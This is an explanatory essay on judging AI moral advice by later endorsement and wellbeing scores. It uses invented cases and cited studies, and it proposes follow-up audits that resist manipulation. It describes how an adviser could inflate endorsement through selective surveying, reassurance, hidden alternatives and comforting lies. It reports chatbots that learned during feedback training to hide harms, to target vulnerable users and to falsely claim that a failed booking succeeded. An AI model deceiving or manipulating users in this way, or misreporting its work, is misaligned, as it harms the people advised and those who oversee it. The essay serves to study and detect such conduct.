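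An adviser can also raise measured endorsement by choosing whom to ask, when and how. Suppose 100 people got the comforting advice and no messages, so 60 endorse it and 40 don't. The survey appears only in the adviser's app, which 54 of the 60 still use but only 15 of the 40 do. Measured endorsement is then 54 out of 69, or 78%, the same as with the messages, although nobody has changed their mind. The adviser could also ask Ana on the boy's birthday, or ask whether she is glad instead of whether she was right. This is the easiest kind of manipulation to detect if someone other than the adviser keeps a list of everyone who got the advice.

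### Whose judgement should count

One might hope to solve the problem by choosing the right moment in a person's life from which to judge. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examined that hope mathematically. In the usual model of a trained system, the system acts in a series of steps, a reward function gives each step a score, and training aims for the highest total. The reward function stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and they let the system's actions change θ. They call this model a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. The total over H steps is then:

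**total = R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(step H)**

Somebody has to decide which θ to use. In one of their examples, a system can show a user conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change he would score each showing at −100, and afterwards at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the totals over three steps are:

| Whose judgement counts | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
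|---|---|---|
| The user at the start | 0 | −300 |
| The user at each moment | 0 | +100 |
| The user at the end | 0 | +300 |

Retrospective endorsement judges advice by the user's final preferences. The converted user also approves of having been shown what converted him, though his earlier self would have hated it. Carroll and colleagues say that judging by final preferences gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people, and in this example influencing the user earns more reward even if there is only one step. They think standard training on human ratings works much the same way, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

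Judging the system by the user's initial preferences removes the reward for converting him, but it creates other problems. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system scores highest by keeping him one, and by winning him back if he begins to have doubts. Or suppose Ben believes at first that what his partner doesn't know can't hurt him. An adviser judged by that belief does best by helping Ben keep the secret. If Ben later changes his mind for good reasons, his new view is ignored, even though the chance to learn something was the main reason for asking him later.

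Judging a system by someone's initial preferences can also reward it for making them miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate being one. An assistant judged by his original ambition should get him to write poetry and keep him at it for as long as possible.

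Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either permits influence people wouldn't want or is too restrictive to be much use. One rule judges by the preferences the person would have developed without the system. Nobody can observe those preferences in Ana's case, and relying on them would leave out any improvement the adviser made to her thinking. Another rule allows the system to act only if every version of the person that could result would prefer the action to inaction. In the conspiracy example, this rule prevents the system from doing anything.

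Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also fit a case in which the influence seems desirable. Ben might dislike every conversation about honesty at first and be grateful for all of them by the end, and his scores could match the conspiracy theorist's exactly. To say that Ben has learned something and the conspiracy theorist has been misled, we need a view about honesty and about conspiracy theories. This matters particularly for moral advice, which is often meant to change how someone sees their duties.

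No waiting period is safe. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple model in which the system can permanently change a person's preferences once. If the changed person is easier to satisfy, judging each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment will reward the change over a long enough period. A shorter period rules out influence that takes many steps or is slow to produce a reward, but it can encourage tricks that backfire later, such as clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the reader's trust. Asking Ana after a year instead of a week gives the effects of bad advice more time to appear, but it also gives the adviser another 51 weeks to influence her.

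### Chatbots that learned to please simulated users

A system may never discover a strategy, even if using it would be rewarded. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn such strategies through ordinary training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already undergone safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their test situations. They had it talk to simulated users, trained it on the users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

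In the setting most like moral advice, a user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. The user acted on the chatbot's advice and then rated the rest of the conversation. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings, and the chatbot learned to leave out the harmful consequences so that more users would go ahead. It was recommending what people would approve of and hiding the reasons against it, which are two of the ways Ana's adviser could win endorsement. Williams and colleagues admit that their setup is unrealistic.

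Another experiment varied how many users the chatbot could win over by harmful means. These users described a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice. The average endorsement rate would barely change as a result, rising by just two percentage points even if all of these users switched from disapproving to approving.

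The researchers had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Without the filter, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk people out of the trip. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

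The experiments used models that are small by today's standards, simulated users, and conversations of one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not clearly increase. The experiments are good evidence that models can learn these strategies through a simple training method without anyone pointing them out, but they don't show whether a system could learn to manage someone's opinion over a year.

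### What comforting advice does to real people

Current assistants already give a lot of comforting advice. In one test, a user asked whether it was wrong to have deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this unconventional behaviour seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship (Stanford University, 2026). The example comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of sycophancy, which means agreeing excessively with users or flattering them.

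In one study, eleven language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged that every one of these posters was, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. The forum's majority can be wrong, but the models also endorsed 47% of actions chosen because they were potentially harmful, including lying and forging a signature.

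Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 participants to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model considered themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply. The effects were larger, with increases of 62% and 43% in feeling right and drops of 28% and 21% in willingness to make amends.

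The experiment on real conflicts is close to a test of manufactured endorsement. Each conflict was over and its facts were settled, but one short conversation changed how people judged their own conduct. A similar conversation just before a survey could plausibly change how Ben judges his silence. The participants answered right after their conversations, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. All of them talked to an AI, so some of the gap between the two groups may come from the non-sycophantic model making people doubt themselves.

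Part of the explanation may be that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found in an exploratory analysis. If Ben's adviser never brings up his partner, Ben may judge his own silence only by what it did for him.

Telling people that a reply is from an AI, or that it is sycophantic, doesn't seem to help much. Participants were just as affected when they believed a reply came from an AI as when they believed a person had written it, and a warm tone made no clear difference. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that sycophantic answers influence even users who recognise them as sycophantic. People also trusted the sycophantic models more and were keener to use them again, so developers who train on satisfaction have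 little reason to remove the flattery.

As described earlier, Claude users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations highly, except where they had acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts. Users who had adopted false beliefs stayed satisfied. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 such cases, including people who had lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble. Most still believed what Claude had confirmed. They would probably have endorsed its advice in a survey, though a wellbeing questionnaire might have picked up some of the harm.

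Severe cases were rare. Claude had the potential to seriously distort someone's beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations and their value judgements in about 1 in 2,100. But in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where people often ask for moral advice, about 8% had at least moderate potential to disempower the user in some way. The problem became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Anthropic's summary emphasises that Claude was going along with what users asked for, not pushing them in a particular direction, so an adviser can manufacture endorsement by giving people the verdict they want.

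### Raising a wellbeing score

An adviser scored on wellbeing can't gain much by persuading Ana that she was right unless this also makes her feel better, but it can try to cheer her up. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, compared 334 people who talked to a chatbot with 193 who wrote journal entries on the same topics. People were happier after talking to the chatbot, and the difference was greatest for unpleasant topics such as depression and guilt. The chatbot partly matched each person's mood but was nearly always more positive, and on unpleasant topics people's messages gradually became more cheerful.

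The researchers measured happiness immediately afterwards, so the result is weak evidence of how anyone's life went. But it suggests that an adviser could raise Ana's score by chatting with her just before she fills in a mood survey. The effect on guilt is a particular problem for moral advice, because if Ben has good reason to feel guilty about deceiving his partner, a conversation that cheers him up improves his score and may also remove his main motive for confessing.

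An adviser can also lower people's expectations. Heffner and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people's momentary happiness depended on how outcomes compared with their expectations. An adviser who warns Ben that his partner will sue could make him feel relieved when the partnership ends without a lawsuit. Ratings of life as a whole can also shift because people may change what they mean by a 5 or a 6, which psychologists call response shift. If Ana's adviser keeps telling her how miserable most carers are, she may rate the same year a 6 instead of a 5. Honest warnings also lower expectations, so a reviewer would have to check whether the adviser's predictions were consistently gloomier than what happened.

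The adviser can also tell comfortable falsehoods. Suppose Ana refuses to take the boy, and her adviser tells her that he is thriving with his aunt when he is unhappy in a care home. She stops worrying, and her satisfaction rises. A hedonist would say that she is better off, at least until she finds out. A desire theorist could answer that she wanted the boy to do well, and he isn't. Her survey score is the same whichever of them is right, and nobody could detect the lie without checking on the boy.

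Some wellbeing measures are harder to manipulate than others, as a trial published in December 2025 suggests. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports on 2,028 UK adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Researchers adjusted the model to range from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warm versions improved people's mood after a conversation by about 2.5 percentage points compared with the cold ones, but this benefit faded over the month.

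On the longer questionnaires at the end, the warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). So a developer who scored advisers on mood after each conversation would choose a warm one, while one who used the monthly questionnaires would have no reason to. The intervals don't rule out very small gains, and the invented gain of 0.05 from comforting advice is at the upper limit of the emotional-health interval.

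The warm versions made people more attached. Sadness at the end of conversations was about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and people were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers didn't ask whether any advice had been right, but people who would miss an adviser may be reluctant to say that it misled them. If so, warmth could raise endorsement for months after its effect on mood has gone.

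### Which measure each method moves

Only some of these methods have been tested on people, so the table gives likely effects, assuming the adviser isn't caught using them.

| Method | Endorsement | Wellbeing score |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the recipient's values or attachments | Up | Up or down, depending on the life they now lead |
| Hiding the alternative | Up | Little change, unless it prevents regret |
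| Reassurance before the survey | Up | Up briefly, if it improves mood |
| Steering towards irreversible choices | Up | Perhaps up, as people adapt |
| Discouraging second opinions | Up | Down, if it leaves them isolated |
| Choosing whom to ask, and when | Up | Up |
| Cheerful talk before the survey | Perhaps up | Up briefly |
| Lowering expectations | Perhaps up, if the result then looks good | Up |
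| Comfortable falsehoods | Up | Up |

If a method raises one measure and lowers the other, a researcher can at least notice the gap. If Ana's endorsement stays high while she loses touch with her friends and her satisfaction falls, someone may ask what the adviser has been telling her. But the same gap could appear because she is keeping a hard promise for good reasons, so it is only a reason to read the transcripts.

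When a method raises both measures, their agreement can look like confirmation. Ana, told that the boy is thriving with his aunt, reports that she is content and that she was right to refuse. Her answers are sincere, but they rest on the same lie. Asking her a third question would probably get an equally reassuring answer, but asking the boy might not.

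## How the two measures can be used together

A developer who has an endorsement rate and a wellbeing score for each kind of advice still has to decide which advice to reward. In the invented example of advice to people like Ben, the honest advice had 70% endorsement and lowered wellbeing by 0.10 standard deviations. The comforting advice had 60% endorsement, which rose to 78% with follow-up messages, and raised wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations.

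### Three rules for combining the scores

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. If *w* is the share of the weight that goes to endorsement:

**score = w × endorsement rate + (1 − w) × change in wellbeing**

With equal weights and no messages, the honest advice scores 0.30 and the comforting advice 0.325, so the developer would reward the comforting advice. The honest advice scores 0.10 higher on endorsement and 0.15 lower on wellbeing. If w is the weight on endorsement and 1 − w is the weight on wellbeing, the two tie when 0.10w = 0.15(1 − w), which gives w = 0.6. The honest advice scores higher overall when w is above 0.6.

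The tipping point depends on the units. Suppose the developer measures wellbeing in points of life satisfaction, and one standard deviation is 2 points. The honest advice now trails by 0.3 points, and the tipping point moves to w = 0.75. A developer who had set w at 0.7 would train the system to recommend confession with one unit and silence with the other.

Even with the units fixed, survey results can't determine the weight. At w = 0.6, one standard deviation of wellbeing counts for as much as 67 percentage points of endorsement, and neither measure shows whether that is reasonable. The developer would have to defend the weight to Ben, who bears the loss if it is higher, and to his partner, who keeps relying on false accounts if it is lower. Stray and colleagues describe one way to give such people a say. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff at a volunteer food delivery service each helped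 build a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on how to balance efficiency against equity. Business partners and promisees could help choose *w* in the same way, though a vote would make the choice fairer without showing that the number was right.

Once the system can send messages after the comforting advice, that advice leads on both measures and wins at any weight. If equally persuasive messages also follow the honest advice, the honest advice leads on endorsement again, but by a smaller margin of 5.5 points, and it needs a weight on endorsement of about 0.73 to win.

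Another rule is to reward whichever advice has the highest endorsement, provided that it doesn't lower average wellbeing below a fixed floor. With a floor of −0.20, both kinds of advice qualify, and the developer rewards the honest advice if there are no messages. With a floor of −0.05, the honest advice doesn't qualify. A floor guards against advice that people endorse even though it seriously harms them, but it doesn't exclude endorsement that the adviser produced, so comforting advice accompanied by messages is rewarded under either floor.

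The floor could also apply either to each person or to the average. Ana lost two points of life satisfaction, one standard deviation on the scale above, so a floor of −0.20 for each person would rule out advising her to keep her promise. A floor on the average would allow that advice, but it would also allow advice that severely harms a few people. A compromise is to count the people who get clearly worse. Luettgau and colleagues counted a rise of two points or more on a short depression or anxiety scale as reliable deterioration. Roughly 6–8% of people got worse even in the group that only chatted about hobbies, so a sensible floor would limit how far the rate of deterioration among people who receive the advice could exceed the rate in a comparison group.

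A recipient whose wellbeing falls below the floor may also need help more than different advice. If Ana is exhausted, the adviser can look for respite care or suggest that she ask her friend for money. It doesn't have to tell her that the promise no longer binds her.

The developer can also keep the scores separate and send cases to a human reviewer when they disagree. Without messages, the honest advice scores higher on one measure and the comforting advice on the other, so a reviewer would read transcripts of both and might notice that the comforting ones never mention the partner. With messages, the measures agree, so the developer would not send these cases for review.

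Reviewing every individual disagreement would also take a lot of work. In Levitt's coin-toss study, happiness correlated at only 0.18 with thinking one had decided correctly. If each measure split people evenly into high and low, the measures would disagree for 41% of people at that correlation. A developer could review only large disagreements, plus a random sample of cases where the measures agree. If the adviser manipulates 2% of its users, a random sample of about 150 transcripts has a 95% chance of including at least one from a manipulated user.

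| Rule | No messages | Messages after comforting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Honest if *w* is above 0.6 | Comforting at any weight |
| Endorsement, floor of −0.20 | Honest | Comforting |
| Endorsement, floor of −0.05 | Comforting | Comforting |
| Review when the measures disagree | A reviewer decides | No review, so comforting |

Combining a floor with human review, including review of the random sample, is easier to defend than adding the two measures together, because nobody has to assign a numerical value to a promise. But the reviewers need their own view of what Ben owes his partner, and they can read only a fraction of the cases. For the rest, the developer needs an endorsement rate that the adviser hasn't been able to inflate.

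### A follow-up study that is harder to manipulate

Suppose a developer runs both versions of the adviser and assigns users to them at random. (An ethics committee might refuse to let researchers tell people at random to hide a mistake. A study could then compare the advice to confess with a neutral summary.) Everyone writes down what they expect to happen, and researchers contact them a year later. Six features of the study would guard against errors described earlier:

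| Feature | Error it addresses |
|---|---|
| An interviewer independent of the adviser, who holds a list of everyone advised | Polite answers, and an adviser that chooses whom to ask |
| Wording and dates fixed in advance | Picking the most flattering question or a good day to ask it |
| Separate questions on the outcome, the decision and the advice | Outcome bias, and mistaking sorrow for a verdict |
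| A random group that gets no further contact from the adviser | Endorsement produced by later reassurance |
| The same questions for people who declined the advice | Counting approval from people who would have approved of either choice |
| A survey of the promisee or others affected | Leaving out the people to whom the recipient owed something |

The interviewer would ask Ben how things have turned out, whether telling his partner was right, and whether the advice was good given what he and the adviser knew at the time. Asking these questions separately helps researchers estimate outcome bias, though it doesn't remove it. Suppose 85% of people whose partners forgave them call the advice good, compared with 45% of those whose partners left. If the two groups' written notes show they told the adviser similar things and expected similar reactions, much of the 40-point gap probably comes from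 people judging the advice by its result.

Researchers should choose the no-contact group at random after the first conversation. If the assignment were available to the system earlier, it might learn to treat the two groups differently from the start. Suppose that, of 1,000 people who got the comforting advice, 500 receive the usual messages and 500 hear nothing more about the decision unless they ask. At the end of the year, 390 people in the first group (78%) and 300 in the second (60%) endorse the advice. Because the groups differ only in the contact they had, contact produced the 18-point difference (95% interval about 12 to 24 points). Researchers would then compare the 60% for the comforting advice with the 70% for the honest advice, also among people who had no further contact.

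A rise like this doesn't prove manipulation, because the adviser might have helped people to cope, or told them something true and relevant that they didn't know. Somebody has to read the messages to find out which happened. Adding a group that receives the same number of neutral messages would show how much of the rise depended on the content of the adviser's messages. Comparison with the no-contact group also can't reveal anything the adviser did in the first conversation, such as leaving out the partner's side, which could only be found by reading the transcripts.

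The survey should ask people who declined the advice about the choice they made instead. For example, someone who was advised to confess but kept quiet would be asked whether keeping quiet was right and whether confessing would have been. Surveying only those who followed the advice could also give flattery too much influence on the feedback. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed advice more often when the AI had flattered them more, though this doesn't show that flattery was the cause.

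Surveying the people affected is easy when they already know about the decision, as Ana's friend does. Partners who haven't heard a confession are harder to survey, because the questions could give away the secret. Researchers could instead describe cases like Ben's to business partners with no connection to the study and ask whether they would want to be told. This is a weaker test, since people may overestimate how well they would take bad news, but it is better than leaving out the partners' side entirely. Stray and colleagues note that driving directions can fill quiet streets with traffic, an effect that a survey of drivers alone would also miss.

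### What the results would justify

Suppose most people who follow advice to confess later endorse their choice, but their wellbeing falls. Their endorsement supports the advice only if people who kept quiet are less likely to endorse their own choice. If 70% of those who confessed say they were right, compared with 30% of those who kept quiet, the developer has some reason to keep recommending confession despite the fall in wellbeing.

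The people who declined to confess weren't a random group, however. Some may have kept quiet because their mistake was trivial or their partner was seriously ill, and they may have been right to. Equal endorsement could then mean that both groups chose well in different circumstances. Researchers could check by comparing people whose mistakes were about equally serious. They should also look at the partners' answers, since effort justification could raise endorsement among those who confessed but not among the people they told.

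Low endorsement with higher wellbeing may involve paternalism, meaning steering someone for their own good without proper regard for their right to choose. Dax Cowart enjoyed the life his doctors gave him, but he never accepted how they did it. If recipients say that an adviser pressured or misled them into a better life, their higher scores don't justify those methods, and the developer should stop using them. But the man who broke his promise and went abroad might reject his adviser's recommendation because it wronged his sister. That complaint isn't about paternalism, and more freedom to choose wouldn't address it. Interviewers therefore need to ask people why they don't endorse the advice.

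When both measures are high, the advice looks good, but before relying on it the developer should check that endorsement is also high in the no-contact group and that the people affected don't report serious harm. Otherwise, both could be high because of a lie that makes the recipient feel better, such as the one about the boy thriving with his aunt.

Low scores on both measures are a strong reason to change advice that mainly concerns the recipient. They are weaker evidence against telling Ben to confess, because his partner may be grateful to have been told before borrowing against his house, even if Ben is miserable and wishes he had kept quiet. The developer might first change how the system gives the advice, for instance by warning Ben that he could lose the firm and suggesting that he see a lawyer before he speaks.

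### What AI developers say they aim for

Two large developers have published standards that resemble these measures. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, accepts the kind of reliance on Claude "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, a user who needs working code may be happy never to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

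This standard is close to retrospective endorsement but differs in two ways. It concerns how much people rely on Claude, and Ana could approve of having asked Claude for help while thinking its advice was wrong. It also concerns what she would endorse if she reflected, whereas a survey records what she does endorse, perhaps after little reflection. Adapting the monthly review that Stray and colleagues proposed could narrow that second gap, by showing her how often she had consulted Claude about the boy before asking whether she was content with that.

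In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic also asks Claude to give weight to users' "long-term flourishing" without being paternalistic or dishonest, and wants people to leave their conversations "feeling better off". The comforting advice would pass a survey of whether users felt better off more easily than the honest advice. But Anthropic also asks Claude to keep high standards of honesty and to consider the interests of people it isn't acting for. It ranks ethical conduct above helpfulness but asks Claude to weigh the two together. It gives no formula for this, so it leaves Ben's case to Claude's judgement.

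OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec. The October 2025 version bars the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis (OpenAI, 2025). It also rules out relationships that undermine a user's capacity or desire for human ones. These rules cover several of the ways of manufacturing endorsement. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses "for user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes from August on how the assistant should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, among other things.

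An assistant that followed the October 2025 text might give Ben neither the honest nor the comforting advice, because the text's default on moral questions is to present relevant context without taking a stance, except where fundamental human rights are at stake. In one of the text's examples, a user asks whether to break up with someone. The approved reply leaves the decision to the user and helps them think about what changed, while a plain "yes" counts as a violation. The closest match in the invented trial is the neutral summary, which gives Ben no recommendation to endorse or regret but still influences him through what it includes. A follow-up study could therefore compare summaries that mention the partner's interests with summaries that don't.

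OpenAI has published measurements of how well its models follow the Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Spec. An automated grader scored each reply from 1 to 7 five times, and the reply counted as compliant if the median score was 6 or 7. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts weren't weighted by importance or by how often people ask such things.

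OpenAI has also reported progress on emotional reliance, its term for signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. According to Search Engine Journal, the company said an updated model gave 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards, based on internal evaluations and clinicians' reviews.

Both sets of figures come from grading what the assistant wrote, so a reply to Ben could comply with every rule without anyone learning whether he later stood by his decision or how his year went. Sharma and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring this for Claude by examining users' ratings and later remarks, but they didn't ask people months afterwards whether they endorsed their reliance on it. Facebook had a similar gap between a stated goal and its measurement. Stray and colleagues reported in 2021 that the company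 had changed several of its recommendation systems to favour "meaningful social interactions", as a proxy for wellbeing, but that nobody had published any information about the outcomes.

### Whether a year is too long to wait

A developer could object that long follow-up is too slow to be useful for training. Guo and Wolfe were testing GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, and by 9 July OpenAI was rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol. A year-long study of the earlier model's advice would finish long after users had moved on to a newer one.

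Cost is another problem. Sharma and colleagues studied about 500,000 rated conversations. If an interview costs £40, following up that many would cost £20 million. Follow-up is also intrusive. Ben may not want a stranger to ring him about the worst week of his career. For a year, the researchers would also have to keep a file linking his name to a mistake he may never have admitted, and a lawyer or a hacker might try to obtain it.

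These are good reasons not to train directly on endorsements collected a year later, but researchers can still use them in a small study to check a faster signal. The developer trains on the faster signal, such as ratings after a week or hindsight feedback from simulated outcomes. Meanwhile, researchers follow up a random sample of people who have agreed to it, and check whether the fast signal ranks different kinds of advice in the same order as the year-later endorsements. Following up 3,000 people at £40 each, for example, would cost £120,000.

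Suppose that after a week, 50% of people endorse the honest advice and 72% endorse the comforting advice. After a year without contact, the figures are 70% and 60%. The one-week rating ranks the two in the wrong order, so the developer should stop using it for advice about confessions. If the one-week figures had been 58% and 51%, they would have been too low but in the right order, and still useful for choosing between the two.

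The audit has to stay out of training, or the system will learn to raise the audited score as well. Stray and colleagues distinguish between adding a measure to the training objective and tracking it when deciding which changes to launch. Using the audit only for launch decisions is safer, because choosing between a few versions gives far fewer opportunities to select for manipulation than rewarding millions of replies does. But a developer who always launches the version with the highest endorsement may still choose the most manipulative one.

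The results can also remain useful after the model that gave the advice is replaced, because the researchers are testing the rating method. If people tend to overrate comforting advice after a week, they will probably do so whichever model gave it. But a new model's advice may please people within the week in new ways, so the researchers would have to enrol new recipients every month to keep checking the method. They could also survey everyone after three weeks, about as long as the UK trial waited, and learn how well those answers predict the ones given after a year. Until a new model's first yearly results arrived, the developer would have to rely on the three-week answers and on reviewers who read the transcripts.
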